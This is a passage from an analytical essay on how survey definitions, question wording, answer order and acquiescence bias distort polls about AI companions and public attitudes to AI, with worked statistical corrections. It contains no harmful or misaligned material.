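Many people in the group would not use the label themselves. When Rainie and Husser asked them to describe their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool I use like a search engine or calculator", 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When a later question asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, so the result nearly doubled depending on how "friend" was defined. Elon University's press announcement,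 *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), applied the phrase "significant emotional or social" to all 27%, which is hard to defend when people could qualify by asking AI for jokes a few times.

In Pew's surveys, about 12% of teenagers and 10% of adults had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. The shares differ because teenagers are more likely to use chatbots at all (64% against 49%). Among people who use them, the shares are almost the same, at 19% of teenagers and 20% of adults. The gap is wider for entertainment, at 47% of teenagers and 25% of adults.

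Elon's data allow a similar check. Thirty-six per cent of online adults under 30 met its definition of a companion user, compared with 27% overall and 14% of people aged 65 and over. Younger companion users were also more likely to have turned to AI when lonely (24% of those aged 18 to 44). If that 24% holds for companion users under 30, about 9% of all online adults under 30 are companion users who have turned to AI when lonely, roughly 1.6 times the figure for adults in general.

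Gallup's 33% is about eight times Pew's 4%. These comparisons suggest that age multiplies the figure by 1.2 to 1.9, so differences in definition and country would together account for a factor of at least four. The effects of definition and country are hard to separate. Gault reports that only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain use AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy, so the average for 16 countries is probably too high for young Americans. People in different countries may also expect different things of a companion. Nearly half of young Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12% in Poland.

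The definition also includes how often someone must do something for it to count. In a Common Sense Media survey, 37% of young AI users said they discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, but this includes 14% who did so less than once a month, and only 13% of the children did so at least weekly. This probably helps explain why the figure is so far above Pew's 12% for teenagers. Another reason is that Pew asked about emotional support, and many teenagers would not use that term for asking a chatbot how to handle a quarrel, though it counts as discussing a personal problem.

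### What the 72% counts

The most publicized figure comes from Common Sense Media, which used it to argue for a ban on AI companions for minors. Its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), accurately reports that 72% had used AI companions at least once. The question was "How often do you interact with AI companions?", and the 72% includes everyone who chose an answer other than "never". Of all the teens surveyed, 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily.

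Respondents read a definition of about 140 words before the question. It described AI companions as being "like digital friends or characters" that hold conversations which "feel personal and meaningful". Its example uses ranged from roleplay with fictional characters to chatting about "anything on your mind". It named Character.AI and Replika, and included a note that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions.

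This definition is careful but hard for teenagers to apply, because they have to decide whether an idle chat with ChatGPT after homework felt personal enough to count. A later question suggests that many of them applied it loosely. Asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 33% of all teenagers chose at least one kind of social use, such as friendship, romance, emotional support, roleplay or conversation practice. If only teenagers who had used a companion chose these answers, then 39% of all teenagers had used an "AI companion" without any social purpose, which is more than half of the 72% who had used one. The survey also found that 46% regarded the companions as tools or programs.

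The shares who chose the uses closest to friendship, romance and emotional support were 9%, 8% and 12%. Respondents could choose several uses, so the share who chose at least one of the three is between 12% and 29%. Even 29% is well under half the headline figure.

Michael Robb, one of the report's two writers, found the figure so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused AI companions with the language models behind them, despite the definition (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). He still thought that many children were probably using companions, which seems fair. The survey supports the claim that a third of American teenagers use AI socially much better than it supports the 72%, and a third would be a striking result for products this new.

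News outlets then changed the definition again. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) correctly reported that general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could count. On the same day, Futurism wrote that Common Sense Media had defined companions as persona-based tools "as opposed to" a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Its readers would conclude that nearly three quarters of American teenagers had used something like Replika. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) put flirting in its headline, although only 8% had used companions for romantic or flirtatious interaction. Klein instead understated social use, writing that about a third of companion *users* had used them for social interaction. That third is a share of all teenagers, and the share of users is about 46%.

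Some respondents also answered questions about companions they had never tried. Robb and Mann asked all 1,060 teenagers how conversations with AI companions compared with conversations with real-life friends, and only 2% gave no response. But 302 of the teenagers had said they had never used a companion, so at least 270 must have rated conversations they had never had. The widely quoted figure of 31% who find AI conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends is therefore partly guesswork, and the answers of the 758 users alone would be more useful.

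### What "AI" brings to mind

The word "AI" has the same problem on a larger scale, because it covers chatbots, thermostats and killer robots. In February 2026, Pew asked Americans for the first time what came to mind when they thought of AI, and let them answer in their own words. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. Others mentioned search engines, social media, medicine, scam calls and many other things, and 8% gave no answer.

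When Pew Research Center asked Americans what they think of first when they hear "AI", chatbots were the most common answer, but most people thought of something else. None of Pew's 20 named categories of answers is about companionship. A few such answers may have been coded as "chatbots" or "other", but companions are clearly not what Americans think of first. So polls about "AI" in general are weak evidence of what people think about AI relationships.

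The newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tried to measure how much these mental pictures change people's opinions. It started from two 2025 polls of Americans that seemed to conflict. Ipsos found people almost evenly split, 42% to 41%, on the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while Pew found 50% concerned about AI and 10% excited. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults matched to the census. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of.

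Overall, 50% agreed that benefits outweigh drawbacks and 20% disagreed. Most people had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. The larger difference was between people who had thought only about their own use and the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Among those who thought only about their own use, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% among those who also considered society.

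Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51% agreement, which is consistent with the reported 50%. The smaller group has about 180 people, so sampling error is far too small to explain the 31-point gap between the groups.

The study cannot show that thinking about society *made* people more negative, because the interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered. Someone who already disliked AI would bring up job losses when asked to explain, and someone who liked it would talk about how it helps with emails. Establishing the direction would take an experiment that prompts a random half of respondents to think about society before they answer. In the replication, only 20% disagreed, compared with 41% in the Ipsos poll, and the article does not explain the difference. The study also did not repeat Pew's question, so its account of why the two polls differ is a guess.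 A person can consistently think that today's products are useful and still feel more worried than excited about where AI is going. The article promotes AI-led interviewing as the remedy for the problem it describes, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work.

Pew's data offer a better test, because Pew asked the same people both questions. In February 2026, 23% of adults expected AI's impact on them personally over the next 20 years to be positive and 31% negative. For its impact on society, the figures were 16% and 40%, so the balance of opinion was 16 points more negative. Among the teenagers surveyed by McClain and colleagues, the balance went from 21 points positive for themselves to 5 points positive for society, also a 16-point drop. Second Raven's two groups differ by 60 points on the same measure. The questions are not the same, but the comparison suggests that people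 do distinguish personal from social effects, and that Second Raven's groups differed in much more than what they were thinking about.

Technical terms are harder still. In 2023 the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to track American opinion on AI and sentience, asked people how many years it would take to create the first "artificial general intelligence". The questionnaire gave no definition, and 34% answered that it already existed. The share was 23% for "human-level AI" and 24% for "artificial superintelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond human ability, so if respondents had used the terms the same way, fewer should have said that superintelligence existed than that human-level AI did. The Sentience Institute left the terms undefined on purpose, to record how the public understands them. The figures are useful for that, but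 they are weak evidence of when people expect any particular technology, because the 34% may have been describing ChatGPT, which was new at the time and quite general in the everyday sense.

### Interviews and definitions

Cognitive interviews are a standard way to catch such misunderstandings before a poll goes out. A volunteer answers a draft question out loud, puts it into their own words and explains how they reached their answer. Testing the Common Sense Media definition this way on a handful of teenagers would probably have shown whether they were counting homework sessions with ChatGPT. The pollster could then have changed the wording before collecting 1,060 responses.

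Each interview takes a skilled person's time, so researchers usually do only a few dozen. That is enough to discover that people misread a question, but too few to estimate how many do. Pew's open question about what comes to mind collects a few words from each of thousands of people, but the answers must all be sorted by hand and show only each person's first thought. An AI interviewer can ask every respondent follow-up questions at little cost, which is the most promising part of Second Raven's approach. But both methods depend on people knowing and accurately reporting what they had in mind, and people often make up a plausible reason afterward.

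A written definition is cheaper and reaches every respondent. It would also make results easier to compare if other pollsters adopted it, but so far they have not. Its main drawback is that it can influence the answer. A definition that tells teenagers companions are like "digital friends" with "meaningful" conversations is close to an advertisement. People who learn from a questionnaire that search summaries are AI may report more use of AI. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey included these summaries in its definition and found that 86% of children used AI, although only 67% had used a chatbot. Both figures are accurate for what they measure, but a headline about children "using AI" will make most readers think of the smaller group.

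Examples can also narrow a question. Pew Research Center asked adults whether they ever used "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and asked only those who said yes about companionship. Someone who talks every night to a character on Replika but never uses ChatGPT might reasonably say no, and Pew would then count them as not using chatbots for company. The effect on the 4% is probably small, since few adults use companion apps and many who do must also use general chatbots. But missing even one percentage point would be an error equal to a quarter of the reported figure.

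Definitions also go out of date. From 2022 to 2025, Pew introduced its question on awareness of AI by explaining that AI learns tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", which was a reasonable description before most people had used a chatbot. Pew dropped the definition in 2026, a year that Gottfried and colleagues mark with an asterisk. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI had been rising by about seven points a year since 2022, but it rose only from 47% to 48% in 2026. Awareness may have levelled off, or dropping the definition may have lowered the figure by leaving people to decide for themselves what counted as AI.

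## How wording and framing change the result

Two people who picture the same companion app may still answer differently if a pollster words the question differently. Researchers call the difference a framing effect when it comes from which aspect of the issue the question brings to mind. Answers also depend on the choices offered, any claims made before the question, and earlier questions in the survey.

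### How a question moves an answer

If people answer from the top of their heads, as Zaller and Feldman argued, a phrase that brings one consideration to mind can change their answer. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about AI companions, six of them unfavourable, and answers with the majority of three she recalls at random. She would answer unfavourably 67% of the time. The chance would rise to 83% if the question mentioned a teenager's death, so that one of the three was always unfavourable, and fall to 42% if it mentioned a lonely widower, so that one was always favourable. A man with nine unfavourable considerations out of ten would answer unfavourably whichever phrase he heard.

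People can also choose only from the answers offered. If a pollster asks whether governments should ban AI companions, someone who wants age checks has to pick a side or skip the question. The choice of verb also affects the result. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 46% of Americans thought the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a matching group thought it should not "allow" them.

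People may also be more likely to choose a strongly worded answer when the other options are neutral. *Accidentally Leading Respondents* discusses a survey of Americans who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 but not for Kamala Harris in 2024. Asked which issue had mattered most to their vote, 29% chose "Ending Israel's violence in Gaza" and 24% chose "The economy". Most of the other options were plain labels such as "Healthcare". The pollster who wrote the piece thinks respondents could tell from the stronger phrase which answer the survey's writers wanted. That is plausible, but nobody tested a neutral label on a random half of the sample, and many of these voters may have cared most about Gaza anyway.

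A statement shown before a question can give respondents the answer. The nonprofit FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions, and rated the statements again. Every definition described AI as a way of processing large amounts of data, and most mentioned finding patterns. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and ratings improved on average. But one of the nine statements was that AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which most participants had just read. One of the two most effective definitions also said that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness, and another of the nine statements was that AI can develop a consciousness. No group rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement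 may also have come from practice.

FrameWorks then surveyed 7,867 people, and these surveys did include groups that read nothing. It finished them in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. A definition of AI as pattern-finding fits a spam filter better than a chatbot that talks to people about their day.

Earlier questions in a survey can have a similar effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nine possible causes, including nuclear war, pandemics, AI and alien invasion, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more. Anyone concerned about one of these causes should logically be concerned about human extinction in general, but specific dangers are easier to picture. A survey that lists addiction, sexual content and suicide before asking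 about AI companions in general would probably find more concern than one that asks the general question first.

### Split-ballot experiments

The standard way to measure the effect of wording is a split-ballot experiment. A pollster divides the respondents at random into two halves and gives each half a different version of the question. Because the halves differ only by chance in age, politics and experience with chatbots, a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. Comparing two separate polls can't isolate the effect of wording, because the polls may also differ in date, panel and earlier questions.

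Luck plays a larger part in such a comparison than in a single result, because both halves vary. For a proportion p and halves of n₁ and n₂ people,

margin for the difference = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n₁ + p(1−p)/n₂)

When a poll tests two wordings on 500 people each and answers are near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two halves is 1.96 × √(0.0005 + 0.0005) = 0.062, or about 6 points. If 55% of one half support a law and 51% of the other do, the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

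Researchers would still miss a real effect of exactly 6 points about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. They usually want to detect a real effect four times out of five, which requires a larger effect or more people.

| People in each group | Smallest difference unlikely to be chance | True effect detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
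| 333 | 7.6 points | 10.9 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

These figures are for answers near 50% and ignore weighting, which widens them. A typical poll of 1,000 people can therefore detect a large wording effect but can't show that wording has no effect.

### The AI pause question

A well-known dispute about the wording of AI polls began in March 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of certain AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 US adults, quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It found that 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. The question gave the case for a pause but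 not the case against.

YouGov tested whether this had mattered. Between April 7 and 11, it polled another 1,000 people, adult citizens this time, and gave each of them one of three versions at random.

| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| The original, citing the letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| The original, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

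The largest gap is 4 points, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two and a half to one in every version. If Americans had no real view on a pause, the critics' argument should have reduced support by more than the one point it did. This counts against the idea that pollsters can get any answer they like about AI.

Each version went to only about 333 people, however, so the test could have missed a real effect of 7 points or more. Respondents had also just answered questions about whether AI might end humanity, so the letter's warning may have added little to what they were already thinking about. It might have had more effect in a questionnaire that opened with the pause question.

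The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second. That 8-point drop is twice the largest gap between versions and probably too large to be due to chance. The first poll came soon after the letter, included adults who are not citizens, and asked different questions beforehand. We can't tell which of these differences lowered the result.

YouGov also changed the questions that came before its extinction item. The first poll asked people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race after they had read about the letter's fears. The second poll asked before mentioning a pause, and listed AI among other possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% were concerned. YouGov changed several things at once and compared two separate samples, so opposite effects may have cancelled out, but the matching results are still some evidence that the worry did not depend on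 the letter.

### One sentence against seven pages

A study from before ChatGPT found similarly small effects from short phrases. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 US adults from a randomly recruited panel in March 2020. One group read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, another that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences and a fourth read neither. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the groups averaged 2.59 (hopeful), 2.41 (fearful), 2.55 (both) and 2.50 (neither). The gap between the hopeful and fearful groups was statistically significant but less than 5% of the scale. Neither of those groups differed reliably from the people who read neither sentence.

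Pictures made no difference by themselves. Among the 16 combinations of pictures and text, the highest average came from people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence (2.70), and the lowest from people who saw film villains such as the Terminator with the fearful one (2.22). The true effect of pairing pictures with text is probably well below this 0.48 gap, because each group had about 120 people, and chance alone would produce a gap of around 0.3 between the highest and lowest of 16 such groups.

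Critics of writing about AI have worried more about human-like language, such as a claim that a system "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes people's views, in a study of 718 Americans recruited online. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts were about either language models or recommendation systems, and each set had two versions, one with human-like language and one without. For example, the human-like version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version had the statement that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

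The researchers compared the versions on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can support a finding of no effect. With the two kinds of technology combined, the results favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

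Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, with strong evidence for both changes. Their views on who is responsible for harm and on AI replacing workers hardly changed. The researchers compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so part of the change may have come from participants guessing what the study was about. Mock news articles had a similar effect in other experiments, where a few hundred words on the risks of AI lowered Americans' support for developing it by more than an article on its benefits raised it.

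A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs, at least in the short run. Most poll questions are only a sentence or two long, so they are much closer to Bingaman's experiment than to seven pages of warnings. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still add up as people encounter the same language every day.

### What to call the system

Changing the name of a technology appears to have more effect than changing the verbs around it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) showed 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "robot", and asked what the thing was like and how well it would do tasks such as hiring or medical diagnosis. In a second study, 622 people read about either a human manager or a system that assigned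 or evaluated a worker's tasks, with only the system's name varied. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

The first study had only about 40 people per term, so it is better evidence that names matter than of how any two names compare. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, made a narrower comparison that is relevant to AI companions. People preferred advice from an "algorithm" to advice from a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow it, both for predicting stock prices and for judging romantic attraction. Their two studies had 115 and 568 participants.

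Hou and colleagues kept the technology's name the same and gave people several pages about it. Langer and colleagues deliberately gave participants almost no information beyond the name. Most poll questions are closer to Langer's design, so a pollster who asks about "AI girlfriends" should expect the name to partly shape the answers.

### How large wording effects usually are

Published experiments exaggerate wording effects, because researchers are more likely to write up a test that found an effect. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA* by reporting every experiment in five telephone surveys conducted between 2012 and 2018. The 110 experiments, on 4,414 people, randomly varied the wording or order of questions.

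| What changed | Experiments | With a significant effect | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two answers | 6 | 2 | 13 and 15 points |
| Order of three answers | 10 | 1 | 8 points |
| Order of questions | 58 | 14 | 6 points on average, where significant |
| Minor wording | 21 | 3 | 9 to 14 points |
| Substantive wording | 15 | 3 | 13 points for one; up to 17 for others |

Including repeats of some experiments, the researchers ran 144 tests, and 31 (22%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven. After corrections for running so many tests, between 7% and 9% remained significant. The effects in the table are probably larger than is typical, because a survey of 800 people can only detect differences of about 7 points or more.

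Some wording changes that sound important made no detectable difference. Telling people that policies would raise the prices they pay had no significant effect in any of nine experiments. The three "minor" changes that did have a significant effect were all to the labels on a rating scale. More people said that governments, businesses or ordinary people were doing "a little" about global warming when the middle of the scale read "a moderate amount" instead of "some" and the next step up read "a lot" instead of "quite a bit".

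The effects are also hard to predict. In one experiment, 62% favoured a cap-and-trade system, which limits companies' emissions and lets them trade permits. When the interviewer began by saying that economists expected the system to make companies find the cheapest way to cut emissions, support fell to 49%, and strong support fell from 36% to 13%. Support fell even though the added sentence reads like an endorsement, and "cheapest" may have made people think of companies cutting corners. The second version also dropped a phrase that stated the policy's purpose.

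Americans have argued about climate change for decades, so their views on it are probably firmer than their views on laws about AI companions. Survey researchers have long expected wording to matter most where opinion is unsettled. Wording effects are therefore probably larger in polls about AI companions than in the climate results, except perhaps on questions about people's own love lives.

### Wording experiments on companion systems

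No published poll seems to have randomly varied the wording of a policy question about AI companions, for example by asking half the sample about an "AI girlfriend" and the other half about a "chatbot for emotional support", or by mentioning children, suicide or loneliness to only one half.

The closest evidence is about people's beliefs about language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched no video. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

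People who saw the companion video gave higher average ratings than everyone else for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), though they still rated the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, and it appeared again in a study of 604 people nine months later. People who saw the companion video also trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video.

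These results suggest that calling a product a companion may change what people think it is. They don't show whether this would raise or lower support for regulation. Someone who thinks a chatbot has something like feelings might want to protect people's relationships with it, or might find it more alarming. A video of nearly five minutes is also a much stronger treatment than one word in a poll.

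### One question written two ways

The two questions below are invented. Both ask what the law should do about companion systems for adults, but the leading one doesn't make this explicit.

| | Leading form | Balanced form |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Experts warn that AI girlfriends prey on lonely people and drive teenagers to suicide. Should the government protect families by banning these dangerous apps, or do nothing? | Some AI chatbots are designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Some people think companies should be allowed to offer them to adults, because adults can decide for themselves and some find them comforting. Others think companies should not be allowed to, because some users become dependent on them or come to harm. What do you think? |
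| Answers | Ban them; Do nothing | Allow them; Allow them only with special safety rules; Do not allow them; I haven't thought about this enough to say |
| Position | After questions about children's safety online | Before those questions |

A description works better in a poll question than the term "AI girlfriends", which covers only some products and brings a particular kind of user to mind. But if the description says "designed to", it leaves out general chatbots that people use as companions, so a pollster who wants to include those has to say so.

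The revised question omits the claim about suicide because it presents a disputed cause as a fact and makes respondents think about children. The word "adults" then tells them whom the proposed law would affect. The revision also omits "protect families" and "dangerous" because they reveal the answer the writer wants. *Accidentally Leading Respondents* recommends checking whether a respondent could guess the question writer's views.

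The balanced form gives one 11-word argument for each side. A pollster could also leave out the arguments, as YouGov did in one version of its pause question. That avoids suggesting ideas to people, but those who know nothing about the subject then answer from whatever they last heard.

Replacing "ban" with "do not allow" lets both sides of the question use the same verb. Rugg's result suggests that some people who would hesitate to forbid anything will choose "do not allow". Neither verb is neutral, so the pollster should report the exact wording with the result.

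"Do nothing" makes opposition to a ban sound negligent, and it doesn't suit people who want rules but not a ban. They can choose the answer about safety rules, but that answer will probably also attract people who have no view, because safety rules sound sensible and the question doesn't mention their drawbacks. People with no view can choose the last answer instead, though some who do have a view will choose it to save effort. The pollster should also reverse the order of the first three answers for a random half of the sample, since the climate experiments found shifts of up to 15 points from order alone.

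The balanced question comes before the items on children's safety for the same reason that it mentions adults. If the survey needs those items first, the pollster can ask only half the sample those items first and report the results for both halves.

If a pollster gave the leading form to 500 people and the balanced form to another 500, the gap would reflect the combined effect of all these changes, and the pollster could not tell which of them mattered. A better design varies several features independently. Two names, two openings and two positions make eight versions, each seen by 125 of 1,000 people. Every comparison still uses the whole sample, because 500 people see each name, each opening and each position. One experiment can then measure all three average effects to within about 6 points. Finding out whether the effects depend on each other, for example whether "girlfriend" matters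 more after a mention of suicide, takes a much larger sample.

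## Why people agree with statements about AI

Both versions of that invented question let people choose between named policies. Many polls about AI instead present a statement, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and ask how far people agree with it. Pollsters like this format because they can reuse the same answer options for dozens of statements. But some people agree with almost any statement, so whichever position the pollster states gains a few percentage points.

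Acquiescence bias, as Jon Krosnick defined it in 1999, is "the tendency to endorse any assertion" in a question, whatever it is about. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites his estimate that the effect is around 10 percentage points. Researchers can measure it by testing a statement and its opposite. If 60% of people with an opinion agree that chatbots make lonely people lonelier, 60% should disagree with the statement that they don't. If only 50% disagree, the bias is 10 points.

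### Why people say yes

In 1981, Schuman and Presser gave three explanations for why people tend to agree with statements in polls. Some people are agreeable by temperament. Some think it rude to contradict an interviewer, or defer to one who seems to have higher status. Others don't know what to answer and treat "agree" as a safe default. People probably also agree more when they put little effort into answering. Zaller and Feldman argue that people answer from whatever is on their minds at the moment, and a statement brings one side of the argument to mind, while thinking of an objection takes more work.

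Deference to an interviewer can't explain much of the agreement in most AI polls, because people answer them alone on a screen. Not knowing the answer seems to matter more. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, corrected online experiments they had first published in 2023. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. Each respondent saw, at random, either a statement or its negation, for example that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump or that he had not.

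On all but one question, more people appeared to hold a belief when pollsters asked them to agree with it than when they asked them to reject its opposite. For example, 64% of respondents endorsed a true statement that the FBI director had told Congress in October 2016 about new emails linked to Hillary Clinton, but only 22% rejected a statement that he had not. Among Americans, the two versions of the question about whether the Chinese government had made the coronavirus as a weapon produced nearly the same result. Gaps were generally larger in China, and Hill and Roberts suggested this was because many of the questions were about American politics and unfamiliar there. If they are right, acquiescence should be a bigger problem for unfamiliar topics, such as AI partners, than for familiar ones, such as taxes.

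The bias also differs between groups, which can create or exaggerate differences of opinion. Hill and Roberts found more bias among younger people, strong conservatives and strong liberals. For some false beliefs, reversing the statement halved the gap between the parties. In IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview for a University of California institute, Hill said he did not fully understand why ideologues showed more bias, since he would have expected them to hold the firmest views.

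Carelessness may account for part of this pattern. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to Hill and Roberts by other researchers, traced a puzzling relationship in the original study to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and concluded that attention checks alone do not solve the problem. Someone who clicks "agree" all the way down the page to collect a payment gives the same answers as someone who is too polite to object. Hill and Roberts also corrected their study in 2025, removing a value of −3,105 that had been entered for 14 people whose education was missing. After the correction, better-educated people were more prone to agree, the reverse of what Hill and Roberts had published and of earlier research, but their main finding stood.

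### Seventy-one per cent for, thirty-seven per cent against

The AIMS survey of 2023 shows how the bias affects a question about AI policy. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on 1,099 US adults who answered a supplement to the main survey between May and July. Excluding people who ticked "no opinion", 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed with the same statement when "oppose" replaced "support". The two figures add up to 108%.

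At least 8% of those with an opinion agreed with both the "support" and the "oppose" statements. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, showed both statements to the same people, then reversed each person's answer to the "oppose" statement and averaged it with that person's answers to the "support" statement and a third one. If two different groups had answered, a chance difference between them could have explained a few of those 8 points.

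Some people who agreed with seemingly conflicting statements about regulating AI may have meant both answers. The statements name no particular regulation, and a person can favour safety tests that delay a product by a month while opposing a law that would stop research for years. Bullock and colleagues asked several questions to capture such "mixed preferences".

A simple correction treats all the overlap as acquiescence. Let a be the share of people who agree with everything, and let s be the share of everyone else who support regulation. If everyone else takes a side and sticks to it, then

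a + (1 − a) × s = 0.71

a + (1 − a) × (1 − s) = 0.37

Adding the two lines gives 1 + a = 1.08, so a is 8%. Putting that into the first line gives s = 0.63/0.92, or about 68%. The correction lowers the reported majority by only 3 points.

The second assumption is optimistic, because some people with no clear view will disagree with both statements. If a tenth of the people outside the agreeable group did so, the same sum gives 2a + 0.9 × (1 − a) = 1.08. The agreeable group then doubles to about 16%, and support among the rest falls to about 65%. People who disagree with everything offset people who agree with everything, so agreement with the two statements can add up to exactly 100% even when the sample includes many people of both kinds.

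In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, the average answers were 4.90 for the "support" statement and 3.40 for the "oppose" one, on a seven-point scale that apparently had "no opinion" in the middle. A consistent person's two scores add up to 8, for example 6 and 2. The averages add up to 8.30, so each is about 0.15 too high if acquiescence raised both equally. Corrected for this, average support is 4.75, still well above the midpoint of 4.

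The percentages alone don't rule it out, but it is very unlikely that all of the 37% who agreed with the "oppose" statement also agreed with the "support" one. That would leave only 34% as clear supporters and nobody as a clear opponent. Once Bullock and colleagues had reversed the "oppose" answers, the three items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77. This statistic measures how closely answers to a set of questions move together, and usually runs from 0 to 1. It would have been far lower if supporters of regulation had also tended to say they opposed it. Pauketat and colleagues published the individual answers, so anyone who doubts the correction can count the people who agreed with both statements.

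The same respondents also answered YouGov's question about a six-month pause in AI development, with answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69.1% supported the pause after reading about the fears raised in the open letter, and 65.9% after reading the critics' argument instead. A pause is a different policy from slowing AI down, but respondents could not support it simply by agreeing with a statement, so acquiescence did not produce the majority for slowing AI down.

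A smaller reported majority might not reflect majority support. If 54% agreed with a similar statement and 8% of the sample agreed with everything, support among the rest would be 0.46/0.92, or 50%, and 54% would also agree with the opposite statement. In general, on these assumptions, most of the rest agree only if the reported figure is above (1 + a)/2, where a is the share who agree with everything. That threshold is 54% when a is 8% and 58% when a is 16%.

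Anthis and colleagues report that 53.0% of respondents to the AIMS supplement agreed with the statement "I support campaigns against the exploitation of robots/AIs". The survey had no opposing version of the statement, so the true balance of opinion is unknown. A headline that most Americans back such campaigns would rest on a result 3 percentage points above half.

### Statements about companion systems

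The correction works in the opposite direction when most people reject a statement. In the February 2025 voter poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 24% agreed that it was acceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots. People who agree with everything would all be in that 24%, so true acceptance was probably lower. The table applies the two estimates of *a* to several statements, but only as an illustration, because the tendency to agree varies between questions and panels.

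| Statement | Agreed | Among the rest, if 8% agree with everything | Among the rest, if 16% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit under-16s from using romantic or erotic chatbots (voter poll, 2025) | 82% | 80% | 79% |
| Regulation that slows AI (AIMS, 2023) | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Campaigns against the exploitation of AIs (AIMS, 2023) | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| Acceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots (voter poll, 2025) | 24% | 17% | 10% |

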